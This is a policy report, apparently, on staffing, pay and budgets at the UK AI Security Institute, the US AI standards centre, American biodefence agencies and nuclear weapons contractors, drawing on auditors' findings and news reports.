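The institute regards pay and retention as serious problems. Its 2026 advertisement for a pay and reward lead describes them as "top priorities" for the director and the chief technology officer. The person hired would work on the technical allowance, develop "non-standard" kinds of reward and gather evidence on pay. The advertisement does not prove that many people have left, because an employer might create such a post either to prevent departures or to respond to them.

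The institute does not appear to publish a turnover rate, so we can't tell from its steady growth how many people it recruits. If technical staff stayed for four years on average, a team of 100 would lose 25 people a year and have to hire about 61 to keep growing by three a month. If they stayed for two years, it would lose 50 and have to hire about 86. These lengths of stay are invented, but they show that the institute could recruit quickly and still spend much of its effort replacing people.

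The institute's published staff totals are too inconsistent to use for estimating turnover. One of its job advertisements, with a deadline in early April 2026, gives a total of around 250, and its advertisement for a director gives about 200 in June. Nothing else suggests that it lost 50 people in two months. It more likely counted differently, for example by including people on loan or unfilled posts in one of the totals.

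Staff may also leave for reasons other than pay. GovInsider reports Wallich's view that rigid promotion structures in the British civil service can frustrate staff. Promotion matters more at the institute because each technical pay band is only £10,000 wide, so a researcher at the top of a band has to move up a level to get a substantial rise. Level 7 is the highest technical band. Wallich left for the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety nonprofit, but the article does not give his reasons.

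Other departures are also hard to interpret. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce announced as a research director in October 2023, had stepped back from the role by February 2024, partly to continue her other projects. Antony Declercq, the former head of institutional strategy, now works on AI policy at the research organisation RAND Europe, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. These individual cases cannot show whether people leave the institute more often than they leave similar employers.

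### Changes at the top

The institute had an interim director for most of a year. Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as the institute's director that autumn, on an interim basis, Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Ilott's promotion was also temporary at first, which may explain why the institute did not immediately look for a permanent successor. By June 2026 his title no longer included "interim", and the institute was advertising his old job.

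When Beaumont left, the institute credited him with guiding it through rapid growth as interim director. But temporary leaders find it harder to win long negotiations over pay or to make promises to recruits about the next few years. Transformer also pointed out that Leung, the chief technology officer, had become the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025, so she was dividing her time between two jobs just as the founding director left.

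The search for a permanent director ended in August 2026 with the appointment of Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology entrepreneur who had helped to establish the institute in 2023, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. He had been head of safety at the original Taskforce and later deputy director of the institute's research unit, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Both men knew the institute well, so it probably lost less knowledge in the change of leadership than it would have with two outside appointments.

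The institute expects the director to stay for at least three years, but the contract does not require it. Ilott remains close to the institute's work. In August 2026 the government chose him to lead a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This is a different body from the Taskforce he directed in 2023.

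The institute lost a full-time technical leader soon after it gained a permanent director. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer and prime ministerial adviser at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. When the Cabinet Office announced the change, it said the Prime Minister would appoint a new adviser, but it did not name a new chief technology officer.

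### More money for more posts

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026. Spread evenly over three years, this would give the institute an extra £40 million a year. A quarter of that would pay for more than 50 extra technical staff, even if each earned £145,000, all of it pensionable. At its past rate of about three a month, the institute would need almost a year and a half to add 50 people.

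The government is creating other bodies that may want the same specialists. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents act outside human control, and £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. If these bodies recruit from the institute, the government may add posts without gaining more people able to do the work.

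## How the US AI institute recruited, and why it stayed small

The US institute can pay most of its specialists about as much as the British institute does, and it can skip part of the usual federal hiring process. Yet in July 2026 it had at most 66 staff, against about 200 in Britain, and by the end of September none of its teams was hiring. It is smaller mainly because Congress gives it only $10 million a year, enough to employ about 22 senior federal specialists. The institute has also lost two directors since April 2026, and it is now unclear how far its leaders answer to the Commerce Department and how far to the White House.

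### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the institute in late 2023. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser at the White House, became director in February 2024, and Elham Tabassi, who had worked on AI risk at NIST, became chief technology officer. In April the Commerce Department announced five more senior appointments, including Paul Christiano, who left a nonprofit research group to become head of AI safety. He still held that post in July 2026, according to Transformer, so the technical leadership has been more stable than the directorship.

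Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. In *NIST Announcements*, Burkhardt (2025), NIST's acting head, told the agency's advisory committee that CAISI would stay within NIST. He also listed seven people with new roles in NIST's management, six of them in acting posts.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI seventeen tasks, including security research, voluntary standards and assessments of foreign AI systems. In December, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers, biosecurity experts and structural biologists to get in touch. NIST planned to offer federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits over the following months.

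By 30 September 2026 the centre's name had changed to CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", which Trump uses to mean AI in general, though researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. The new name therefore doesn't mean the centre has stopped testing ordinary models. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, which work on the security of AI agents, measurement in real settings, chemistry and biology, cyber capabilities, frontier models and partnerships.

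### Hiring without ranking

US agencies normally rate and rank job applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets NIST skip both steps in occupations where it has a "severe shortage of candidates". NIST used it to advertise a technical post on the team that assesses frontier models at its AI centre, then called CAISI. Everyone who met the minimum qualifications would go straight to the hiring manager, and NIST could fill further posts from the same pool.

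Other federal rules still applied. Applicants had to show experience of customer service and three other general skills, and could not use a degree to meet the requirements. NIST would read only the first two pages of a CV, which left little room for a researcher's publications. Applicants also had to certify that they had not used an AI model to answer four optional questions.

The job was less secure than a traditional civil service career. NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition, but could also require a one-year trial period. At the end of the trial, the recruit would lose the job unless NIST certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest. NIST could consider its own needs as well as the recruit's performance, so even a good evaluator might lose the job if the agency's priorities changed.

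CAISI employs only US citizens, which rules out the many AI researchers in the United States who are foreign nationals. Its employees must also work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

### Pay and its exceptions

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule (GS), a pay scale with fifteen grades. NIST has its own pay bands but uses the GS grades for comparison. The advertised post was in the top two bands, IV and V. Band IV required a year's experience at the GS-12 level, and band V required a year at the GS-14 level.

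The highest salary on the General Schedule in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, almost identical to the UK institute's limit for technical staff. The pay limit therefore can't explain why the American centre is so much smaller.

The US institute can exceed the limit for some senior people by creating "senior level" or "scientific and professional" posts, which have a separate pay scale, or by appointing people to the excepted service, which is outside the competitive civil service. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the centre will need these exceptions for its senior researchers and team leaders. It is unclear how often the centre has used them.

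### Borrowed staff

The centre can also get help from people it doesn't employ. Guest researchers work at NIST while employed by another organisation. The team that measures AI in real settings takes part in a National Academies research fellowship scheme, which has application rounds in February and August. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, some nonprofits and state governments can lend staff to federal agencies. Other agencies can send employees on "details", and the home agency keeps paying the salary if the detail is non-reimbursable.

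An employer with $10 million a year has good reason to borrow staff whom another organisation pays. But that organisation can call them back, and a new recruit gains little from a supervisor who leaves after six months. IFP regards such staff loans as stopgaps that could not sustain even a minimal version of the centre.

### What $15 million buys

IFP has estimated what it would cost the centre to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan. Its rates give a cost per employee:

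1. The salary is $195,200, the top of the General Schedule.
2. Benefits, facilities and other internal costs bring this to about $350,000. IFP multiplies the salary by 1.8, because NIST's internal operations cost 1.78 times as much as its salaries.
3. Another 10% for overhead makes $385,000.
4. Contracts and grants add 10% of that amount and computing adds 8%, so the final cost is 385,000 × 1.18, or about $454,000.

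At $454,000 per person, the centre's $15 million for fiscal 2026, including the loan, would fund 33 people. Of that total, staff and overhead would take about $12.7 million, contracts $1.3 million and computing only $1 million.

The table applies the same rates to other budgets. Except in the row for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, the staff numbers are calculated from IFP's rates and are not IFP's own headcounts.

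| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15m | the same, plus half of the loan | 33 |
| $20m | House bill | 44 |
| $26m | IFP's "limited" centre | 57 |
| $27m | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84m | IFP's "equipped" centre | 185 |
| $100m | amendment withdrawn in the House | 220 |
| $67m–$155m | Federation of American Scientists | 80–150, technical staff only |

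The centre probably has closer to 33 staff than 66, unless many of them are junior or other organisations pay them. If it had 66, the most that Transformer's comparison with Britain allows, its $15 million would come to only $227,000 for each. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per person, the $15 million would pay for 43 people even if the centre spent nothing on overhead, contracts or computing.

The figure of 185 is less certain. IFP puts staff costs for the centre's four main areas of work at $52 million, enough for 149 people. It then assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which raises the total to between 163 and 173. Programme costs that IFP does not itemise could account for the difference between that total and 185.

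IFP also says its ratio of technical to support staff is in line with the UK institute's, but only about half of that institute's 200 people are technical. Many of the others work on policy, which IFP budgets for separately, so the two ratios aren't quite comparable. Still, if the American centre needed the British mix, only about 93 of its 185 staff would be technical.

The limited centre would run basic tests on new American and foreign models, including whether they can help with weapons and cyberattacks. The equipped centre could test more often, work closely with intelligence agencies and carry out all its tasks. IFP thinks some of the work could use even more people. For example, nobody yet knows how to test reliably for hidden backdoors in a model, so additional researchers could try different approaches.

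*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a more expensive plan for an enlarged centre, "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The running cost is roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, about twice IFP's cost per employee, partly because the Federation's figure spreads the cost of all staff over the technical ones. The plan also includes a computing facility, cut off from outside networks, that could protect a company's model from theft by a foreign state.

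Both plans come from people who want a larger centre, and neither tests how much each extra employee would reduce risk. They are more useful as cost estimates. Even IFP's limited version needs $11 million more than the centre had in 2026.

### What Congress has considered

In the fiscal 2026 budget agreement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, Congress gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research but only "up to" $10 million for the centre, so NIST could have spent less than $10 million on the centre.

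The President's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's budget to $27 million, with $11 million as a base and $16 million to test frontier models faster and assess Chinese ones. The administration asked for a centre almost twice as large in the same year that it removed one director and lost another. IFP notes that the request predates Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and considers $27 million too little now.

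The House bill would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte, its sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because he did not yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources instead attribute the lower figure to a House rule that prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million.

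The bill limits the centre's funding and also caps the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap and then withdrew that amendment too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do much the same work as now, slightly better. At IFP's rates, that sum would pay for only 11 more people than the centre could afford in 2026.

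The bill had still not reached the House floor in mid-September, and Obernolte hoped to combine it with others for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January. Democrats, who will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), could write a different one.

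NIST could also move money to the centre from its other work. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take $69 million, about 8% of the $843.9 million that NIST (2026) had for its laboratory programmes that year. But those programmes had already lost $13 million since 2025, and the House's spending bill for 2027 would cut NIST's research by another $119 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. A laboratory director facing that cut would have good reason to resist a transfer to the centre. The bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

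### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre. The White House removed him four days later. Officials there had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

A government may reasonably hesitate to let someone judge his former employer's models, but it can usually manage the conflict of interest by making him sell his shares or keeping him out of certain decisions. Removing him altogether may discourage other candidates. Leading AI companies employ many of the people best able to test frontier models, and those people might now wonder whether having worked there could get them removed too.

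Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, was a more conventional choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). On 21 July, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported his resignation. The Commerce Department did not explain why he left. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, an agency with a budget of $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026.

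Someone who joined the centre in March would have worked under Burns, Fall and Raman by the end of July. If NIST had put that person on a one-year trial, whoever was in charge the following March would decide whether they stayed. As in Britain, a temporary head can also promise recruits less. The centre publishes no figures on applications or rejected offers, so outsiders can't tell how many people the turnover has put off. NIST's 2025 dismissals and the halt in the centre's published assessments may also have discouraged some candidates.

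### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA summarised. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. By November former officials described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

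A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. There is some evidence for this. When the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models earlier in 2026, the centre had apparently tested one of them, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision. Some supporters also expect that a White House link would bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could help it recruit, and specialists may accept lower pay if they think the government will act on their work.

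Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings if technology companies disliked them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects to treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to handle in secret, because this neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, the centre may attract more people who want to advise on security and fewer researchers who want to publish.

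If the move takes three senior officials away from managing the technical work, the centre will also be able to train fewer people at a time, even if its advice reaches the president faster. The three are 9% of its 33 staff and probably a much larger share of those able to supervise new recruits.

### No team is hiring

The centre's careers page, which NIST updated on 30 September 2026, listed each of the six teams as "not hiring at this time", and the notices were still there on 19 November. The date of the update does not show when recruitment stopped, because NIST was also changing the centre's name throughout the page. The centre may still gain a few people through the research fellowships, which remain open in principle.

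NIST has given no reason for the stop, but the budget is a likely one. The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended on 30 September. Without the loan or an increase from Congress, the centre's budget would fall from $15 million to $10 million, enough for 22 people instead of 33 at IFP's rates. A manager who expected that would stop hiring even if good candidates were applying. The lack of a permanent director and the plan to move senior staff are other possible reasons.

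Even with new money, the American centre would take time to grow. At the UK institute's hiring pace of about three researchers a month, it would need about nine months to go from 33 people to the 59 that $27 million would pay for, and more than four years to reach 185. The Federation of American Scientists wanted to recruit the 80 to 150 technical staff in its plan between the twelfth and eighteenth months, which would mean hiring at least 13 people a month, more than four times the British rate.

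## How biodefence agencies are staffed, and the gaps auditors found

American biodefence agencies have far larger budgets than the US AI centre, yet auditors have found them short of doctors, laboratory inspectors and people to manage contracts.

Auditors found three different problems. Some agencies have vacant posts, some have staff who lack a skill the work requires, and some haven't worked out how many people they need, so nobody can say how large the shortfall is. More money would fill many of the vacant posts but would do less for missing skills, and an agency that doesn't know its needs could easily spend the money on the wrong people.

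### Who does the work

Five groups of specialists do much of the federal government's biodefence work.

| Work | Employer | Main specialists | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing vaccines and drugs | BARDA, part of ASPR | biologists, project managers, contract specialists | federal employees and contractors' employees |
| Inspecting laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens | Federal Select Agent Program | microbiologists, veterinarians, security and building specialists | federal employees |
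| Emergency care | National Disaster Medical System, part of ASPR | doctors, nurses, paramedics, funeral directors | intermittent federal employees |
| Research on animal diseases | National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, Kansas | microbiologists, veterinarians, building engineers | federal employees |
| Detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | a Homeland Security office, until 2026 | detection specialists, trainers for local emergency services | federal employees |

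Few specialists at biodefence agencies do only science. An inspector, for example, has to understand ventilation as well as viruses, because a faulty air system can release a pathogen.

### Emergency responders

In June 2018 ASPR set a target of 6,290 responders for the National Disaster Medical System by multiplying the number of teams it had by the number of people it wanted on each. By December 2019 it had enrolled 3,667, or 58% of the target, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020).

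| Type of team | Teams | People wanted per team | Target | Enrolled, December 2019 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster medical assistance | 57 | 85 | 4,845 | 2,703 | 2,142 |
| Trauma and critical care | 3 | 118 | 354 | 212 | 142 |
| Mortuary | 10 | 86 | 860 | 611 | 249 |
| Victim information | 1 | 52 | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| Veterinary | 1 | 179 | 179 | 90 | 89 |
| Total | 72 | — | 6,290 | 3,667 | 2,623 |

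The target allows for responders having other jobs. A disaster medical assistance team has 85 positions but deploys with 35 people, so ASPR can send a full team if about 41% of its members are free. At that rate, the 2,703 people enrolled in 2019 could have staffed about 32 teams instead of 57. Fewer would be free in a pandemic. If only a quarter of those enrolled could leave their jobs, ASPR could staff 19 teams.

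ASPR had already run short of medical staff during the 2017 hurricanes, when it relied on the Defense Department for some of them. It was also short of coordinators. According to Government Executive's *HHS Lacked Adequate Staffing in 2017 Hurricane Responses, Watchdog Finds* (2019), ASPR sent only a few liaison officials to the emergency centres in the US Virgin Islands and kept rotating them, which made it slow to find and pass on patients' medical information.

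GAO mainly criticised ASPR's target of 6,290 responders. ASPR had not considered how many responders it would need for a nationwide emergency or several disasters at once, or which specialists could treat children, pregnant women or the elderly. It also had not accounted for other federal medical staff, such as the uniformed officers of the Public Health Service. The real need could therefore have been higher or lower.

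The health department (HHS) accepted all five of GAO's recommendations. But it objected to the references to COVID-19 because it considered a pandemic beyond the system's primary scope, according to a Politico item in ANCOR's *Capitol Correspondence* (2020). A smaller roster would be easier to defend if the system were only for regional disasters, but by late March 2020 ASPR had sent about 1,200 of its responders, roughly a third of everyone enrolled, to help with COVID-19.

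Slow hiring made the shortage worse. Congress gave HHS direct-hire authority for responders in 2018, and 1,447 people accepted offers under it. GAO (2020) found that in March 2020 the department was still processing 163 of these hires, some more than 16 months after their offers. ASPR had no monthly hiring goals, and it paused planning for a second direct-hire authority until it had finished with the first.

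The department also appointed all 1,447 for two years, renewable once for two more, although it had previously given responders indefinite appointments. ASPR and the HHS hiring office each told the auditors that the other had made this decision. These people would have started reaching the four-year limit in about 2023, and the roster has shrunk since then. Expired appointments may explain part of the fall, though GAO does not mention them as a cause.

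ASPR had 4,239 responders in February 2023 and 3,569 in March 2026. Between those dates it lowered its target from 6,290 to 4,575. The shortfall is now 1,006 people, down from 2,623 in 2019, but only because of the lower target. ASPR has 98 fewer responders than when GAO first examined the programme.

To set the new target, ASPR studied a scenario of two successive hurricanes and reviewed ten years of deployments. It also considered how hard responders had been to hire and its limited funding. The target is useful for budgeting, but it is a weaker guide to how many people an emergency would require because it already allows for those limits on hiring and funding. GAO nevertheless accepted the new figure and closed its recommendation on the target.

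GAO has kept open its recommendation that ASPR find ways to reach the target. In May 2026, ASPR officials told the auditors that they had decided to stop hiring and spend their limited funds on keeping existing responders trained and ready, although they still say they need 4,575 responders.

Training has depended on irregular funding too. In August 2022 ASPR held its first in-person training summit, for over 1,400 people, but as of December 2023 it expected to have no money for more sessions. Officials said that for several years they had been able to train responders only with supplemental funds, which Congress provides outside the regular budget.

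GAO found in 2020 that HHS could not tell whether its online course on protective equipment worked until responders were in the field, where a mistake could expose them to infection. ASPR has since added a compulsory evaluation survey to its online courses, and GAO has also closed that recommendation. A survey can show that a lesson was unclear, but it is weaker evidence that a nurse can safely take off a contaminated gown.

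### Countermeasure developers and their contracts

ASPR's workforce, excluding intermittent responders, grew from 1,055 people in September 2019 to 1,856 in September 2022. Contractors' employees made up 479 of the 801 added, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024). ASPR used emergency pandemic money to hire them quickly and expected to employ fewer as that money ran out. Its permanent staff grew more slowly, from 656 to 882, but the number of biologists among them tripled, from 30 to 92.

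The biggest shortage ASPR identified was of people to manage contracts. In April 2022 a consultant reported that ASPR lacked 165 contract specialists, who negotiate and administer contracts, and 431 contracting officer's representatives, who monitor the work and give technical guidance. In September 2022 ASPR had 90 acquisitions staff.

This kind of shortage limits how much BARDA can gain from hiring more specialists. For example, another biologist who can pick promising vaccines adds less if nobody has time to negotiate with the manufacturers.

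The consultant had compared ASPR's contract workload and staffing with those of similar agencies, using data from a period of exceptional pandemic spending, so the permanent need is probably smaller. Federal agencies also often appoint existing scientists and managers as contracting officer's representatives. ASPR could therefore have met part of the need for 431 by training existing staff, though they would have had less time for their other work.

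ASPR was slow to hire partly because it had no authority to appoint staff until September 2023, so it paid other agencies to advertise its jobs and make the offers. Hiring through the HHS hiring office had taken 170 days on average, though the office had cut this to 106 by August 2023. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, took 72 days. Most of the people OPM hired for ASPR went to BARDA or the strategy office, so BARDA probably filled its posts faster than the rest of ASPR.

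ASPR then began building its own hiring office. GAO objected that ASPR had set a goal for saving money but none for speed or quality. ASPR also planned to recruit 41 personnel specialists, although a consultant had recommended 61, and had no detailed plan for attracting them during a government-wide shortage. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's two recommendations about the office.

By April 2025 ASPR had written performance measures and filled 23 of a revised total of 38 posts. Ten more people had accepted jobs, but the federal hiring freeze of January 2025 cancelled their offers. GAO closed the recommendation on recruitment and credited ASPR with meeting 86% of its goal. That figure is right only if it includes the ten people who never started, and without them it falls to 61%.

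A more basic problem was that ASPR did not know which staff it needed most. Managers in each office asked for the posts they wanted, and finance officials checked whether the budget would cover them. Nobody compared the requests with the agency's overall goals. ASPR had studied its contract staff, and an office that works to increase domestic production of medical supplies had calculated that it needed 39 more people, but nobody had assessed staffing needs across the whole agency.

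HHS agreed with GAO's two recommendations on this point. In March 2024 ASPR commissioned an assessment of its entire workforce, which the consultant finished in March 2025. That same month, HHS announced that it would move ASPR into the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). GAO closed both recommendations, but an assessment of ASPR as a separate agency may not reflect the needs it would have after such a merger.

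### Inspectors of dangerous pathogens

CDC and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service each employ inspectors for the Federal Select Agent Program. In August 2017, 7 of CDC's 51 inspector posts were vacant. The animal and plant health service had 11 posts, up from 7 in 2015. Together they had at most 55 inspectors. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) counted 276 laboratories in the programme, or about five for each inspector.

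Inspectors from the animal and plant health service generally spent between half and three quarters of their time travelling, while CDC capped its inspectors' travel at 40%. The programme aimed to issue each inspection report within 30 days, but CDC missed this target for 36% of its reports in 2015 and 27% in 2016, and one report took 224 working days. Late reports can delay a laboratory in correcting a safety fault.

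They can also hold up research. Laboratories need the programme's approval before major changes, such as adding space, and getting it could take a year or more. One laboratory told GAO that it had lost a grant while it waited. Another inspector might help scientists outside government get more done, a benefit that a count of inspections would not include.

Some inspectors lacked skills their work required. The animal and plant health service had asked a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems, which was outside his expertise, although it hired a specialist in laboratory buildings in August 2017. Some of its inspectors relied on CDC colleagues for knowledge they lacked, which created a conflict of interest when they inspected CDC's own laboratories.

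Most inspectors had advanced degrees, so they mainly needed continuing training in subjects such as engineering, decontamination and new laboratory techniques. They rarely had time for outside courses. They also had to compete for training money with agency scientists, who took priority if they were presenting research at a conference.

CDC had written a workforce plan for its half of the programme in 2016, and the animal and plant health service had identified its needs in a separate business plan. GAO recommended a joint plan, since the programme might otherwise duplicate some skills and lack others. Both agencies agreed. They assessed training needs together in 2017 and completed a joint workforce assessment, mainly about inspections, by October 2019. By September 2020 they had created twelve joint courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones. GAO accepted this work as meeting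 its recommendation, but did not report how many inspector posts were still vacant.

The programme could also save inspectors' time without hiring anyone. Laboratory staff complained to GAO that inspectors checked whether a "Rob" on one list was the "Robert" on another. Experts doubted the value of counting vials, because a thief could take a little material from one and grow more. By 2020 the programme had begun to schedule inspections according to each laboratory's size, pathogens and past violations, which should direct more of the inspectors' time to the riskiest laboratories.

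Great Britain avoids the conflict of interest by giving the job to an independent health and safety agency. GAO found that British regulators concentrate on preventing accidents and cover all potentially hazardous pathogens. The American programme covers only a list of select agents (66 in 2017) and has historically focused more on preventing theft. These differences make it hard to tell from inspector numbers alone which country has enough inspectors.

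### The animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, is a $1.2 billion laboratory for research on dangerous animal diseases. The Department of Homeland Security transferred it to the Agriculture Department in February 2024. GAO had reviewed the Agriculture Department's staffing plans by April 2020, but the building itself later proved a serious obstacle.

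The Agriculture Department's inspector general, USDA OIG (2026), found that Homeland Security had not properly prepared the laboratory to house animals for high-containment research or to get approval to work with select agents. The Agriculture Department had accepted it without a complete commissioning report, which should confirm that a building's systems work as designed. The problems had cost the department $78.4 million by April 2026. That sum would pay more than 200 senior federal specialists for a year at the $350,000 each that IFP allows.

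The Salina Post (2026) reported in August that the facility's two laboratories for the most dangerous animal diseases were not in use. A microbiologist hired to work in them would have had to do something else until engineers finished the repairs.

The facility was also short of staff. In February 2025 it dismissed about a dozen probationary employees, most of them in administrative jobs (KSHB 41, *‘About a dozen’ administrative jobs cut at federal research facility in Manhattan*, 2025). Kansas senator Jerry Moran visited the facility that November and warned that it lacked both scientists and operations staff (Sen. Jerry Moran's office, 2025). In a letter to the agriculture secretary, he asked her to exempt it from the federal hiring freeze (Moran, 2025).

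The department granted the exemption by late January 2026, according to Great Bend Tribune's *Summer 2026 internship and page applications available*. RAV3N's *Open Positions*, a list of jobs at animal-disease laboratories, shows that the facility was recruiting research microbiologists and a director of operations that summer. The warning about staff came from a senator who wants the facility in his state to succeed, not from an auditor, and it is less precise than GAO's counts of responders and inspectors. Still, granting the exemption suggests the department took the shortage seriously.

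### The homeland security office

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office brought together several of Homeland Security's programmes against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. GAO reviewed the merger plan in 2016 and recommended that the department follow established practices for combining organisations. The department agreed, asked employees for their views and formed a leadership team. GAO later observed that the office still had low morale and faced doubts about whether its programmes worked.

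In *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), GAO directors Sherman and Bawden told a Senate committee that the office could improve both morale and its services to partners. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) reported progress on some of the problems, but the office had remained at the bottom of a 2022 survey of the best places to work in government. Low morale can cause a staff shortage if specialists leave, and adding posts would not help much if new recruits left for the same reasons.

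The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office no longer exists, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), a blog post about Congress's changes in the department's 2026 spending bill. The department has dispersed the office's staff and functions, and a civil servant is to coordinate the remaining work. At least one training group moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had cut staff without first assessing how many it needed, according to a GAO report summarised in HSToday's *GAO*. If the rest of the office's staff also moved, the department may have kept most of its specialists, but it will be harder to tell how many people it has working on biological threats.

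### Which gaps money would close

Agencies have satisfied GAO on 19 of the 20 recommendations in its reports on responders, ASPR and the select agent programme. The open one is about filling the vacant responder posts. Agencies can often meet a recommendation by writing a plan or commissioning an assessment, but they need a continuing budget to employ more people.

| Gap | Kind of gap | Latest known position | Would money close it? |
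|---|---|---|---|
| 1,006 responders | unfilled posts | hiring stopped, May 2026 | largely, if it lasts |
| Practical training for responders | missing skills | depends on available funds | largely |
| 165 contract specialists at ASPR | unfilled need | estimate from April 2022 | partly; hiring was also slow |
| 7 select agent inspectors | unfilled posts | vacancies in August 2017 | partly; heavy travel makes people hard to keep |
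| Inspectors' knowledge of laboratory buildings | missing skills | joint courses since 2020 | partly; inspectors also need time to train |
| ASPR's overall staffing needs | unknown need | assessment finished March 2025 | only the cost of the study |
| Select agent programme's overall staffing needs | unknown need | joint assessment finished by October 2019 | only the cost of the study |
| Staff at the Kansas laboratory | unfilled posts | recruiting, summer 2026 | partly; it also needed an exemption and repairs |

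Some evidence suggests that higher pay helps fill jobs. GAO reported in January 2025 that Maine fully met its need for public health nurses after raising their pay and speeding up hiring. Because the state made both changes together, it is unclear how much the higher pay helped on its own. ASPR's 16-month delays suggest that hiring speed matters too.

Public health funds also often come with a time limit, which makes them difficult to use for hiring, according to CIDRAP's *GAO*, an article about the same report. ASPR avoided this problem during the pandemic by using contractors' employees, who made up 89% of the staff of its vaccine distribution office in 2022. This was fast, but ASPR may have lost much of what those people had learned about buying and distributing vaccines when the emergency funds ran out and they left.

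Even permanent funding would solve only part of the problem with responders. If ASPR enrolled another 1,006 doctors, nurses and paramedics, it could send more help to a region hit by a hurricane. But enrolling them would not increase the number of clinicians in the country, so the larger roster would help much less in a nationwide epidemic.

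## How nuclear laboratories and arms-control bureaus are staffed

The nuclear weapons complex relies on contractors even more than biodefence does. NNSA sets the work and checks the results, while its contractors employ almost everyone who does it. The contractors have mostly hired as many people as they planned to, but NNSA has long had fewer staff than it needs according to its own studies, and this has weakened its supervision of weapons programmes. The State Department has only a few hundred arms-control officials, who rely on the weapons laboratories for much of their technical knowledge.

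### The contractor model

The US government has paid outside organisations to run its weapons laboratories and plants since the wartime Manhattan Project. *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), a Congressional Research Service background report for Congress, lists the current operators. For example, the Battelle Memorial Institute, Texas A&M University and the University of California jointly run Los Alamos, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia.

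The Department of Energy (2025) reports that the contractors employ about 65,500 people, or 33 for each of NNSA's roughly 2,000 federal staff. GAO's 2024 figure of 55,000 was lower mainly because it left out the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Employment at the other seven sites grew by only about 3,000, or 5.5%, between 2022 and 2025.

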